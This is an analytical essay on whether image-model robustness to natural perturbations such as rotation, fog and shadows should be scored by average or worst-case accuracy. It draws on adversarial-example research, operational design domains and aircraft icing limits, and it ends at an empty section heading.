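# Whether natural image perturbations should be evaluated as if chosen adversarially

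## The dispute and the terms it needs

Robustness testing checks whether an image model still gives the right answer when the picture changes but the object in it does not. Rain, fog, a tilted camera and a low sun all change pictures in this way. A tester can draw such changes at random and count the errors, or search for a change that makes the model fail. Many search methods come from research on attackers. Some researchers now apply them to weather and camera angles, which nobody chooses in most deployments. Others object that this is the wrong way to judge a model.

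Suppose a tester rotates a photograph of a stop sign in one-degree steps, from 30° left to 30° right, and runs a road-sign classifier on the 61 resulting pictures. The classifier gets 58 right but labels the sign "speed limit" at 11°, 12° and 23° to the right. The tester can correctly report either 95% accuracy for this sign or a failure, since the range contains an angle at which the classifier misclassifies it. A bent pole or a badly mounted camera could produce any of the three angles without anyone wanting the error.

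The numbers are invented, but real classifiers have behaved like this. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) found that Inception-v3, a standard image classifier at the time, recognised an object such as a fire truck in some orientations but not in others, and that a rotation of as little as 8.02° could cause an error. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted images by a single pixel and found that, in models that were then state of the art, the internal representations of about 40% of them changed significantly.

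The evidence is more mixed for current vision-language models. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first would produce the second. When the correct answer was yes, GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the pairs of photographs but only 53% of the pairs of printed letters. This result is weak evidence about reading signs, because a model could fail the matching task and still read a tilted letter.

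### Perturbations, attackers and operating conditions

A natural perturbation is a change to an image that could arise without an attacker, such as rotation, shift, fog, rain, glare or low light. The perturbed image is usually written T(x; θ), where x is the original image and θ is the setting of the perturbation. Each value of θ is one condition, such as a rotation of 12 degrees or a given density of fog.

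For rotations and shifts, T is simple enough to write down. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, turn the image by an angle α around its centre and then slide it by δu and δv pixels. (They call the angle θ; here θ stands for all three numbers together.) The pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos α − v sin α + δu

v′ = u sin α + v cos α + δv

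Snow has no such formula, so testers must either use a renderer or learn T from data, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes with its "models of natural variation". Either way, T must not change the correct answer. An arrow sign turned by 90° is a different instruction, so a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

There is less agreement about what an adversarial example is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition that requires an attacker to have "intentionally designed" the input to cause a mistake. The stop sign at 12° then counts if somebody bent the pole to fool the classifier, but not if a lorry backed into it. Engstrom and colleagues require only that the new image look similar to the old one and that the classifier label it differently. The glossary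 in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, doesn't mention intent either. It defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour. Yet the same document excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from its scope. The stop sign hit by the lorry therefore arguably fits the glossary's definition but falls outside the document's scope.

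Where there is an attacker, testers describe him with a threat model, a statement of his goals, knowledge and abilities. For the stop sign, the goal might be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The attacker might know the classifier's internal weights or see only its answers, and he might be able to put stickers on the sign but not to touch the car's software. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, want a threat model even for work with no security purpose, because without stated limits no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. (Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the attackers in most of this research resemble real ones.)

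Fog has no goals or knowledge, so a threat model for it reduces to a list of permitted changes. For a deployed system, that list should come from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers declare it fit to operate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the definition in the driving-automation standard SAE J3016, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The European aviation regulator EASA has adapted the idea for machine-learning components. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports EASA's definition and objects that people use "ODD" both for the conditions they would ideally cover and for those they can specify.

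An ODD in this sense gives a range of conditions but not their frequencies, which an average requires. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy; another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither made an error, but they averaged over different populations, and the customer's population differs from both.

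### Two scores

Let Θ be the range of allowed conditions and P a probability distribution over Θ. Let c(x, θ) equal 1 if the model gives the right answer on T(x; θ), and 0 otherwise. E is the expectation, or probability-weighted mean.

Average accuracy = E_x [ E_θ [ c(x, θ) ] ], with θ drawn from P

Worst-case accuracy = E_x [ min_θ c(x, θ) ], with θ anywhere in Θ

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers when conditions are drawn at random from P. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right under every condition in Θ, so an image counts as wrong if the model fails on it under even one condition. Both scores average over images, so worst-case accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model will classify any particular sign correctly.

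A hypothetical comparison tests two models on 1,000 images, each under 100 equally likely conditions, for 100,000 tests per model. Model A fails on every image under one of the 100 conditions. Model B fails on ten images under all 100 conditions and never fails on the other 990.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 100,000 tests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
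| Images right under every condition | 0 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 99% |

A and B differ in their failing shares, where the failing share is the probability that a randomly drawn condition makes the model fail on a given image. It is 1% on every image for A, while for B it is 100% on ten images and zero on the other 990. Average accuracy is one minus the mean failing share, so it is 99% for both models. Worst-case accuracy, on a finite list of conditions like this one, is the proportion of images whose failing share is zero, regardless of how large the other shares are. If A failed on each image at one condition in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would still score 0%.

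If the range is continuous, a model might fail at one exact angle that has probability zero under P. This failure would not change the average, but the image would still count as an error in the worst-case evaluation.

The score also depends on whether each image gets its own worst perturbation or all images share one. Carlini and colleagues write the worst case as a maximum loss inside the expectation, which gives each image its own, and the formula above does the same. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) puts the minimum outside, so that all images share the one perturbation that makes overall accuracy lowest. Model B scores 99% by either formula. Model A's score by the second depends on how its failures are distributed across conditions, which the table doesn't show. The score is 0% if A fails on every image at the same condition, but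 99% if the failures are spread evenly over the hundred conditions, because accuracy is then 99% at each of them. A shared perturbation suits a fog bank that covers every sign on a road at once, and separate perturbations suit signs that lean in different ways.

Computing either minimum requires finding the bad conditions. A worst-case search is any procedure that looks for a condition under which the model fails on a given image, and a search that misses failures overstates worst-case accuracy. Suppose the tester of model A tries ten of the hundred conditions, picked at random, on each image. The search finds the failing condition for about a tenth of the images, so the tester reports a worst-case accuracy of about 90% when the true figure is zero. An average over the same ten conditions would be close to the correct 99%.

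### Three meanings of "adversarial"

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that the literature commonly divides robustness into adversarial and natural, where natural robustness is robustness to perturbations that occur spontaneously where the system is deployed. This division is by origin, but "adversarial" can also describe how a tester finds the inputs or scores the results, and both uses can apply to perturbations of natural origin. For example, Engstrom and colleagues call a loop over a grid of rotations an "adversary" in a paper that is partly about benign settings. Three things therefore need separating: an agent who intends the failure, a search optimised against the model, and a score that reports the maximum loss.

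A perturbation can be intentional without depending on the model or being evaluated by its worst case. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning. They add that any attack procedure that does not depend on the model "ultimately defines a distribution over inputs". A tester who knew how often vandals bag signs could therefore sample bagged signs at that rate and report an ordinary average. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a similar mix of deliberate and natural causes in one experiment, where the stop sign has altered contrast, texture and colour, the fog density is 71.43%, and the sun stands 10° above the horizon. Somebody would have to alter the sign, but in the experiment that change is one setting alongside the fog and the sun.

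Aircraft collision-avoidance testing is a clear example of search with no hostile agent and no worst-case score. If a system lets a near mid-air collision happen with probability one in a billion, plain simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate that probability, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, which simulates encounters likely to end badly more often than they would occur, then weights the results to correct for this. A dangerous encounter simulated a thousand times too often gets a weight of one thousandth. The tester can keep adjusting the sampling based on the failures found so far, so this is a search against the system under test, but it produces an unbiased estimate of a failure probability, which is an average.

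Adaptive stress testing, a related method, uses an "adversarial agent". In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), this agent is a learning algorithm that picks disturbances, including weather loads, to make a simulated system fail. The agent exists only in the test, and its reward favours the most probable failure rather than the most damaging one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) distinguishes "falsification", which means finding individual failures, from "failure probability estimation", which means working out how likely failures are.

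A worst-case score without intent or search is easy to construct. An evaluator can fix the 61 angles in advance, run every image at all of them whatever the model does, and count only the images the model gets right at every angle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, has a score of nearly this kind. It groups 544 questions into families of four close variants and estimates how often a model answers all four correctly four times over, for 16 right answers out of 16. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Nobody was attacking the models, and 16 of the 18 tested came out after the questions were complete. However, the team kept a question only if at least one model on an earlier panel had failed it, which amounts to a mild search against the tested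 models' predecessors.

Models also fail when none of the three is present. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) applied the same imperceptible change to every image, and the networks' answers changed 30% of the time.

### The two positions

Defenders of average-case evaluation start from the conditions a deployed system will meet. Tilted signs and foggy mornings occur at certain rates, and users encounter the resulting errors at those rates. Any learned model probably fails somewhere in a large enough range of conditions, so another counterexample adds little information. Wiesbrock holds that a single failed test does not show that a model is defective, that one error in 10,000 cases may be quite satisfactory, and that test cases must appear in proportion to how often they occur. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022), a theoretical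 paper on learning from corrupted observations, makes a similar assumption about farming, where pests and bad weather corrupt the data but typically not as an adversary would. On this view, a worst-case score measures performance against an adversary who is not there, and a team that optimises for it may lose accuracy on the signs that drivers actually pass.

Defenders of worst-case evaluation accept that no adversary chooses the weather, but they point out that P is also unknown. Much of the danger lies in the long tail, the many conditions that are each rare but together make up a material part of what a deployed system encounters, and random tests are poor at revealing rare failures. Carlini and colleagues list worst-case testing as a motive separate from defence against attackers. They argue that if a determined search cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen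 randomness will not do so either. On this view, assuming an adversary is useful for finding failures even if no real one exists.

The two camps would give model B the same score. They disagree about model A, which is wrong only once in a hundred tries but misreads every sign in at least one condition.

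## Deciding whether anyone controls the conditions

Model A, which fails on every image under one condition in a hundred, would be useless as a copyright filter. If the conditions are a hundred crops and rotations of a video, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs at most a hundred tries to find a version that gets past the filter. In a car, the conditions might be a hundred tilts of the camera. Nobody picks the tilt to defeat the model, and if all tilts are equally likely, the model misreads one sign in a hundred.

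The pirate example comes from a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, who note that people already evade filters by cropping a video or refilming a television screen. People who doubt that a test needs an adversary usually start with this paper, but its argument is narrower than is often assumed.

### The critique of small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by "action space", meaning what an attacker is able to feed to the model.

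| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no human can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any change that keeps its content | The boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a human | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
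| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the first two rows, the attacker has to work from an image selected by chance. The pirate belongs in the second row because his viewers will tolerate an obvious crop as long as they can follow the fight.

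Most research on defences studied a different setting. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used the "standard rules", under which the attacker receives a random image and may alter its pixels as long as the change, measured by a mathematical norm, stays below a fixed limit. These rules most closely match the first row of the table, for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real system. The norm is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

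Authors often motivated these rules with a story about an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the attacker would do better to knock the sign over, which works against every model, in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle pattern may fail on the model the car uses. Even without an attacker, a car has to cope with signs blown over by the wind, intersections with missing signs, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

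Their "test set attack" makes the same point about accuracy. The attacker changes nothing. He submits ordinary images and waits for the model to get one wrong, which will happen sooner or later because every defence they surveyed had some ordinary error. Many of the defences increased that error. If a defence raises it from 4% to 8%, to take invented figures, the attacker's expected wait falls from 25 images to 12.5. (Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissents in the same paper and holds that for security the ease of finding and repeating an error matters more than the number of errors.)

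### What follows when nobody attacks

Gilmer and colleagues criticise only defences that researchers justify by security and that deal with small perturbations of correctly handled images. They exempt work with other motives, such as better generalisation, and the wider literature that treats learning as a game against an opponent. An engineer who rotates images by up to 10° to see whether a drone's camera will cope makes no claim about security, and the rotation is not small by the usual norms. The critique is therefore no reason to call a worst-case test of rotation a mistake.

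Without an attacker, the engineer can't defend a worst-case score as a measure of security and needs another reason to use it, such as not knowing how often each condition occurs. If training against the worst rotation makes the model less accurate on upright signs, someone still has to show that the improvement on tilted signs is worth the loss.

Gilmer and colleagues' point about attacks that ignore the model also applies to fog. When a company releases a new model, the distribution of fog does not shift towards that model's weak spots, so a tester can sample from it.

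Gilmer and colleagues recommend measuring error under random transformations and holding some families of transformation out of training to stand in for unforeseen changes. They call the rotations and shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' work "a good start" on mapping the changes that preserve content. Either side can cite this remark, since Engstrom and colleagues both sampled rotations and searched for the worst. Gilmer and colleagues add that random changes tend to disturb a model less than optimised ones, so a good result under sampling would not show that the model could withstand an intelligent opponent. They do not dismiss the errors that a search finds, because "errors found by adversaries solving an optimization problem are still just errors".

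### The argument since 2018

Later reviewers have mostly agreed with the critique. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. The problems it lists include attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and attacks that academics carried out without malice. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) judged that the 2018 complaint "still partially holds up", although researchers had by then begun to study non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

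Two papers extend the complaint to network security. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports the criticism that researchers there borrowed unrealistic threat models from computer vision. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had evaded an intrusion detector by using a model's gradients, the internal quantities that guide most academic attacks. This finding is weak evidence about cameras, and a successful evasion may leave no record.

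The most considered defence of the standard rules comes from Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mainly about language models. They accept that small perturbations were a toy problem and ask authors to state whether they are studying real security or advancing scientific understanding. But they value a toy problem on which researchers can measure progress, and they regard robustness to small perturbations as necessary for security, though not sufficient. It is necessary only if there is an attacker. An attacker who can change an image in any way that keeps its content can also change it very slightly, so a model that fails on slight changes is not secure against him. A model that nobody attacks can have the same weakness without ever receiving an image that exposes it.

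Rando and colleagues also distinguish progress against average-case vulnerabilities from progress in worst-case security, where they think language models have barely improved. The distinction matters more when there is an attacker, because an attacker who finds a rare failure can repeat it at will, while a failure caused by rare weather happens only as often as that weather occurs.

Other researchers have moved towards treating natural variation as if an adversary had chosen it. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) recommends widening threat models to cover shifts in the data and noisy or distorted images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* trains models against the worst natural variation that a generative model can produce. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) uses attack algorithms to search over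 rotation and contrast, which stand in for turbulence and changing light. This work does not rebut Gilmer and colleagues, who objected to security claims about small perturbations.

### Attacks made from shadows, fog and light

Attackers can also exploit weather and light. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, fooled sign classifiers with a triangular shadow. They set its lightness to 43% of the unshaded area's, the average in a collection of real shadows, and used a search algorithm to move its corners to reduce the model's confidence in the right label. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of US signs, after an average of 91 queries to the model, and on 90.47% of German signs, after an average of 127. They then used a piece of cardboard to cast such a shadow on a real 25 mph sign in sunlight and filmed the sign while moving towards it. The classifier misclassified the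 sign in all 220 frames, nearly always as 35 mph.

The outdoor test covered one sign, and the researchers drew the box around it by hand in each frame, so the classifier never had to find it. The method also needs a single strong light source. The 98% success rate doesn't measure how often a tree's shadow causes an error, because the search placed the shadow where it would do the most harm. Retraining the models on random shadows cut the attack's success to about 59% on the US signs and 74% on the German ones. Sampling conditions during training therefore helped a good deal, but an attacker who could choose the shadow still succeeded more than half the time.

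In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added artificial fog to aerial and satellite images, comparing fog left to chance with fog optimised to fool the models. Most models kept over 90% of their normal accuracy under unoptimised fog at the density used for the attack. Optimised fog fooled them on 96.79% of the images they had previously classified correctly in one dataset and 99.96% in another.

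However, the optimised part has little to do with fog. The attack adjusts the fog layer in 20 steps of at most one brightness level (out of 255) per pixel, and the adjustable layer makes up 48% of the final image. The optimisation can therefore change a pixel by at most about 10 levels compared with ordinary fog. Rando and colleagues give 8 levels as an example of a limit under the standard rules, so this is close to a standard small-perturbation attack on a foggy image. Zhuang and colleagues do not describe a way to produce such fog in the air. Their attacker edits the image file directly and so has less need to use fog.

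Leaves are easier for an attacker to place. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) describes sticking a leaf to a sign as if the wind had blown it there, and claims "plausible deniability" as an advantage. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) warns that visible projected light is easy to trace to its source. Concealment partly answers the objection that an attacker could simply knock the sign over, since a road crew will soon put a fallen sign back up. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but they regard this as a convenience that attackers can do without.

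It is uncertain how well such attacks would work against cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sticker attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Only two of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, though an attack that did work could be completely reliable. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because a car that has detected a sign keeps it in memory until it has driven past, so an attack that hides the sign must succeed whenever the car could detect it. The same memory should protect a car from a tilt that causes errors in a few frames, but not from a shadow like the cardboard one, which fooled the classifier for the whole approach.

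### When somebody controls part of the scene

A person who shades a sign chooses the shadow but not the distance, angle or brightness at which each car's camera records the sign. Zhong and colleagues therefore chose the shadow that worked best on average over random variations in conditions like these. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) does the same for an attack with infrared light, averaging over perspectives and rotations that fit a sign about 2 metres above the ground and a camera at 1.5 metres. So even people who design attacks average over the conditions an attacker cannot set.

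An evaluator can copy them. Let a stand for the settings that the attacker chooses and n for those left to chance, so that θ = (a, n). Then

Accuracy under partial control = E_x [ min_a E_n [ c(x, a, n) ] ]

The minimum is taken outside the average over conditions because the attacker must choose before knowing the conditions. If the attacker can observe the weather before acting, the minimum moves inside the average, and the score either falls or stays the same.

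A hypothetical sign gets equal traffic at noon, at dusk and at night. The classifier is always right when the sign is clean. Sticker A makes it misclassify the sign only at noon, sticker B does so only at dusk, and nothing does so at night.

| Who chooses what | Accuracy on this sign |
|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 100% |
| An attacker puts up one sticker and leaves | 67% |
| An attacker swaps the stickers between noon and dusk | 33% |
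| The tester searches over stickers and times of day together | 0% |

The last figure applies only if an attacker chooses when everyone drives. A tester who reports it is assuming that the attacker controls the time of day just because the attacker controls the sticker.

Choosing when to act can also be a form of control. A burglar can't make fog, but he can wait for a foggy night before walking past a security camera. This is the test set attack applied to weather. If the camera fails on 1% of nights and he comes on 100 nights with independent conditions, the probability of at least one failure is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If he knows that fog causes the failures, a weather forecast is enough for him to choose a night.

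Someone can also control a setting without being able to make much use of it. The pirate's control of the crop helps him only as far as he can learn which crop works. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user at the first forbidden upload. Under that policy the pirate gets one guess, and if he knows nothing about model A, his chance of success is 1%.

### The same sun every morning

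A driver can be exposed to a bad condition repeatedly without anyone intending it. Zhong and colleagues simulated a piece of cardboard, fixed one metre from a sign, whose shadow would fool a classifier at 8:30 each morning. On a German 30 km/h sign, the errors lasted from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52. A badly placed advertising board could cause the same errors by accident. If the shadow is harmless for the rest of a twelve-hour day, a driver who passes at random times encounters the error about once in 260 passes. A commuter who passes at 8:29 encounters it every clear morning until the sun's path shifts with the season. A commuter who drives into a low sun at the same hour each day is also exposed repeatedly.

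The sun's position does not depend on the model, even though the errors it causes look like the work of an opponent. Retraining the classifier will move its weak spots, and an attacker would respond by looking for the new ones.

Concentration changes who encounters the errors. Suppose 10,000 commuters each pass one sign 200 times a year and the failing share is 1%, so there are about 20,000 misreadings. If conditions vary independently from trip to trip, each commuter gets two misreadings on average, and 87% of them get at least one. If each commuter's conditions never change, about 100 commuters get 200 misreadings each and the rest get none. The fleet's average accuracy is 99% in both cases. If every misreading carries the same small risk of a crash, the expected number of crashes is also the same, but in the second case those 100 or so commuters bear all the risk.

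Those hundred people can fairly object to the average, but a worst-case search over all conditions would address their objection only crudely. A better method is to compute an average for each route or driver over the conditions each one meets, and then look at the worst of those averages.

The case for testing every condition is stronger when a condition is permanent and the tester can't tell which users will have it. Camera tilt is an example, since a camera that leaves the factory tilted by 11° stays that way. If model A's failures all occur at the same tilt, one car in a hundred can't read any signs, and the accuracy of the other 99 doesn't help its owner. A manufacturer would want to know the accuracy at each tilt separately, even though nobody chose the tilts.

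### Questions to ask about each parameter

An evaluator should answer these questions separately for each parameter, such as rotation, fog density or sun angle, because the answers can differ between parameters in a single test.

1. Can anybody set this parameter, or choose the moment when it takes a certain value, and would he gain from a wrong answer? If not, a worst-case score needs a justification other than security.
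2. Does he have an easier way to get what he wants? Where knocking over the sign would do, a sturdier classifier won't stop him, and the money may be better spent on a car that copes with missing signs.
3. How much can he find out about the model, and how many tries does he get? If his choice can't depend on the model, the tester can sample it like any other condition.
4. Which of the remaining parameters does chance decide, and does he see them before he acts? The answer fixes the order of the minimum and the average.
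5. If nobody sets the parameter, does each user pass through the whole range or stay at one value? Users who stay at one value need a score of their own.

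## Setting the range of conditions from the operational design domain

Even if nobody controls the fog, a tester still has to decide how thick to make it in the test. This choice strongly affects a worst-case score, because widening the range can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The operational design domain (ODD) is the obvious place to look for limits. It also supports an argument for worst-case testing that doesn't assume an attacker.

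### The declaration as a promise

Suppose a developer declares that a car can drive itself whenever visibility is at least 100 metres. The developer chose that limit, and buyers rely on it because they can't test it. The declaration makes no exception for low sun, so if the car fails on a morning when visibility is 120 metres and the sun is low, the declaration was false, even if such mornings come once in ten years. Similarly, a bridge with a 10-tonne weight limit is defective if it collapses under a 9-tonne lorry, however few 9-tonne lorries use the road. On this view, any failure inside the declared domain is a defect, and the tester should search the whole domain for one.

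The argument is a good one, but it doesn't support worst-case accuracy as defined earlier, which counts an image as wrong if the model fails on it under any condition. No image model reads every sign even at noon in clear air, so "fit to operate" can't mean free of errors. It has to mean that the model meets some stated requirement, such as reading 95% of signs, in every condition the domain includes. The score that checks this is

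Lowest accuracy in the domain = min_θ E_x [ c(x, θ) ], with θ anywhere in the ODD

Here all images share one condition, so model A meets a 95% requirement if its failures are spread evenly over the conditions. If its failures are all in one condition, it reads no signs in that condition, and a buyer who relied on the declaration has a legitimate complaint.

The objection is that conditions in a domain differ greatly in frequency and harm. Suppose that, in every million kilometres, a fleet drives 20,000 into a low sun and 100 in thick fog. Its detector misses one vehicle per 100 km in low sun and ten per 100 km in fog, for totals of 200 and 10 misses. With the same effort, an engineer could eliminate the 10 fog misses or cut the sun misses by a tenth, which would prevent 20. The lowest-accuracy score favours the work on fog, but that is the better choice only if a miss in fog does more than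 twice as much harm as a miss in low sun.

Defenders of the ODD argument can reply that the developer was free to exclude thick fog, which would remove only 100 km of service in a million and make the declaration true. This seems right. Developers can reasonably use frequency to decide which faults to repair first, but a condition's rarity doesn't justify continuing to declare a car fit for it when the developer knows that it isn't.

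### From metres of visibility to pixels

Published taxonomies help a developer list the conditions. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing the ODDs of automated driving systems, sorts their attributes under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Fog belongs to the environmental conditions. A taxonomy is only a checklist, though, and an entry such as "visibility at least 100 m" is not yet something a tester can apply to a photograph. (Some parameters need another source altogether. The range for camera tilt, for instance, should come from the manufacturer's mounting tolerances.)

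Fog scatters a constant fraction of the light in each metre. The share of an object's light that reaches a camera at distance d, called the transmittance, therefore falls exponentially:

t(d) = exp(−β d)

The attenuation coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which transmittance has dropped to 5%. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = ln 20 / V, or about 3/V, so a visibility of 100 m means a β of 0.03 per metre. The foggy image is then a mixture:

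foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

Since t depends on distance, the tester needs to know how far away the object in each pixel is.

The distance that matters depends on the task. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* requires a car to detect a stop sign before the sign is closer than the car's stopping distance. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, that distance is 25.84 m on dry asphalt and 50.72 m on wet. The formula gives these transmittances:

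| Visibility | β per metre | Transmittance at 25.84 m (dry) | Transmittance at 50.72 m (wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0.0075 | 82% | 68% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 68% | 47% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 46% | 22% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 21% | 5% |

Suppose the white letters on a sign are 150 brightness levels above their red background in clear air. Fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the remaining difference is 150 times the fraction of the sign's light that gets through. On a wet road in 100 m visibility, 33 levels remain at the point where the car must start braking, and in 50 m visibility about 7 remain.

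An ODD should state which threshold it uses to define visibility. Some engineers use 2% instead of 5%, which makes β about 3.9/V. A visibility of 100 m then means a transmittance of 14% at the wet stopping distance, instead of 22%.

The scale on which the tester samples also matters. If he draws the fog density β evenly between 0 and 0.06, half of his images have a visibility below 100 m. If he draws visibility evenly between 50 m and 1,000 m, about 5% do. The average score can differ greatly between the two, although both look neutral. The lowest accuracy over a given range is the same on either scale, which is an advantage when nobody knows how often each density occurs.

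### Boxes and their corners

Developers often state ODD limits one parameter at a time, such as a minimum visibility and a maximum rainfall rate. Together the limits form a box, and each corner of the box combines several extremes. Some of these combinations may never occur. For example, the thickest fog often forms on still, clear nights, so it seldom coincides with heavy rain. But fog and rain each tend to make detection harder, so a worst-case search will often end up at the corner that combines them, and the resulting score will describe conditions that a car may never meet.

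Separate limits can also cover less weather together than each does alone. If each of three limits includes 99% of hours, between 97% and 99% of hours fall within all three. The figure is 99% if the same hours break all three limits, and 97% if no hour breaks more than one.

The easiest remedy is to apply physical constraints, for example by forbidding snowfall at 25°C. Constraints remove impossible combinations but leave very unlikely ones. The tester can exclude these too by using a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination, but estimating one takes a lot of data, and data are scarcest at the extremes, where the tester needs them most.

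A tester can also replay recorded weather, so that every combination in the test has happened. But the record is finite and can miss rare combinations. Ten years of hourly readings from one weather station cover 87,600 hours, yet a combination that occurs there once in 50 years on average has only about an 18% chance of being among them.

### Limits chosen by probability: aircraft icing

Aircraft engineers combined all three remedies more than seventy years ago. The severity of icing depends mainly on a cloud's liquid water content, drop size, temperature and extent. Lewis and Bergrun (1952), in *A Probability Analysis of the Meteorological Factors Conducive to Aircraft Icing*, analysed 1,038 sets of measurements from 252 encounters with icing over the United States. For any combination of water content, drop size and temperature, they estimated the probability that a random encounter would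 have at least that much water, drops at least that large and a temperature at least that low, all at once. As a physical constraint, they assumed that clouds below −40°C hold no liquid water, because clouds that cold consist almost entirely of ice crystals.

For cumulus clouds on the Pacific coast, these are some of the water contents, in grams per cubic metre, that go with a probability of one in 1,000:

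| Drop diameter | 0°C | −18°C | −29°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 microns | 2.65 | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| 30 microns | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 45 microns | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Separate limits on the amount of water, drop size and temperature, each wide enough to include all nine entries in the table, would also allow 2.65 grams of water in 45-micron drops at −29°C. That is 265 times the amount in the table for that drop size and temperature.

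Lewis and Bergrun then checked the "maximum" icing conditions that an earlier report had recommended to designers. They found that about one encounter in a thousand would exceed any given "continuous maximum" or "intermittent maximum" condition. That figure counts only encounters that are worse than a single combination in all three respects at once. In their example, an engineer designs a jet engine's inlet vane for one such combination, and 6.57% of encounters still overload it. An encounter can overload the vane without being worse in all three respects because, for example, less water is enough if the drops are larger.

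Engineers still use limits derived from this work. According to Jeck (2002), in *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)*, US aviation rules have contained them since 1964. He describes them as the 99th percentile of water content for a given temperature and drop size, a different measure from the one-in-1,000 figure. Designers of military aircraft have often asked for lower percentiles, accepting more risk to save weight and power.

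Jeck also stresses that each limit is an average over a stated distance. For 15-micron drops at −10°C in layer clouds, the limit is 0.6 grams of water per cubic metre over 17.4 nautical miles but 0.28 over 100. ODD entries for fog also need an averaging distance or duration, since a two-second patch and an hour of fog at the same density are very different tests.

The icing rules are a precedent for requiring a system to cope at the limits instead of on average, and for choosing those limits by probability. Choosing limits this way has known weaknesses. The one-in-1,000 figures for Pacific cumulus are extrapolated from fewer than 50 encounters, on flights whose pilots were looking for ice. The envelope also left out supercooled large drops, and the US aviation regulator did not add a separate set of conditions for them until 2014 (FAA, 2014).

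A bigger difficulty is that testing an image model at the limits of a range may miss failures within it. More water in the same cloud generally means more ice, so a heater that works at the limit will usually work with less water. But the classifier in the opening example read the stop sign correctly at 30° and misread it at 11°.

### ALONSO: mapping the inside of the domain

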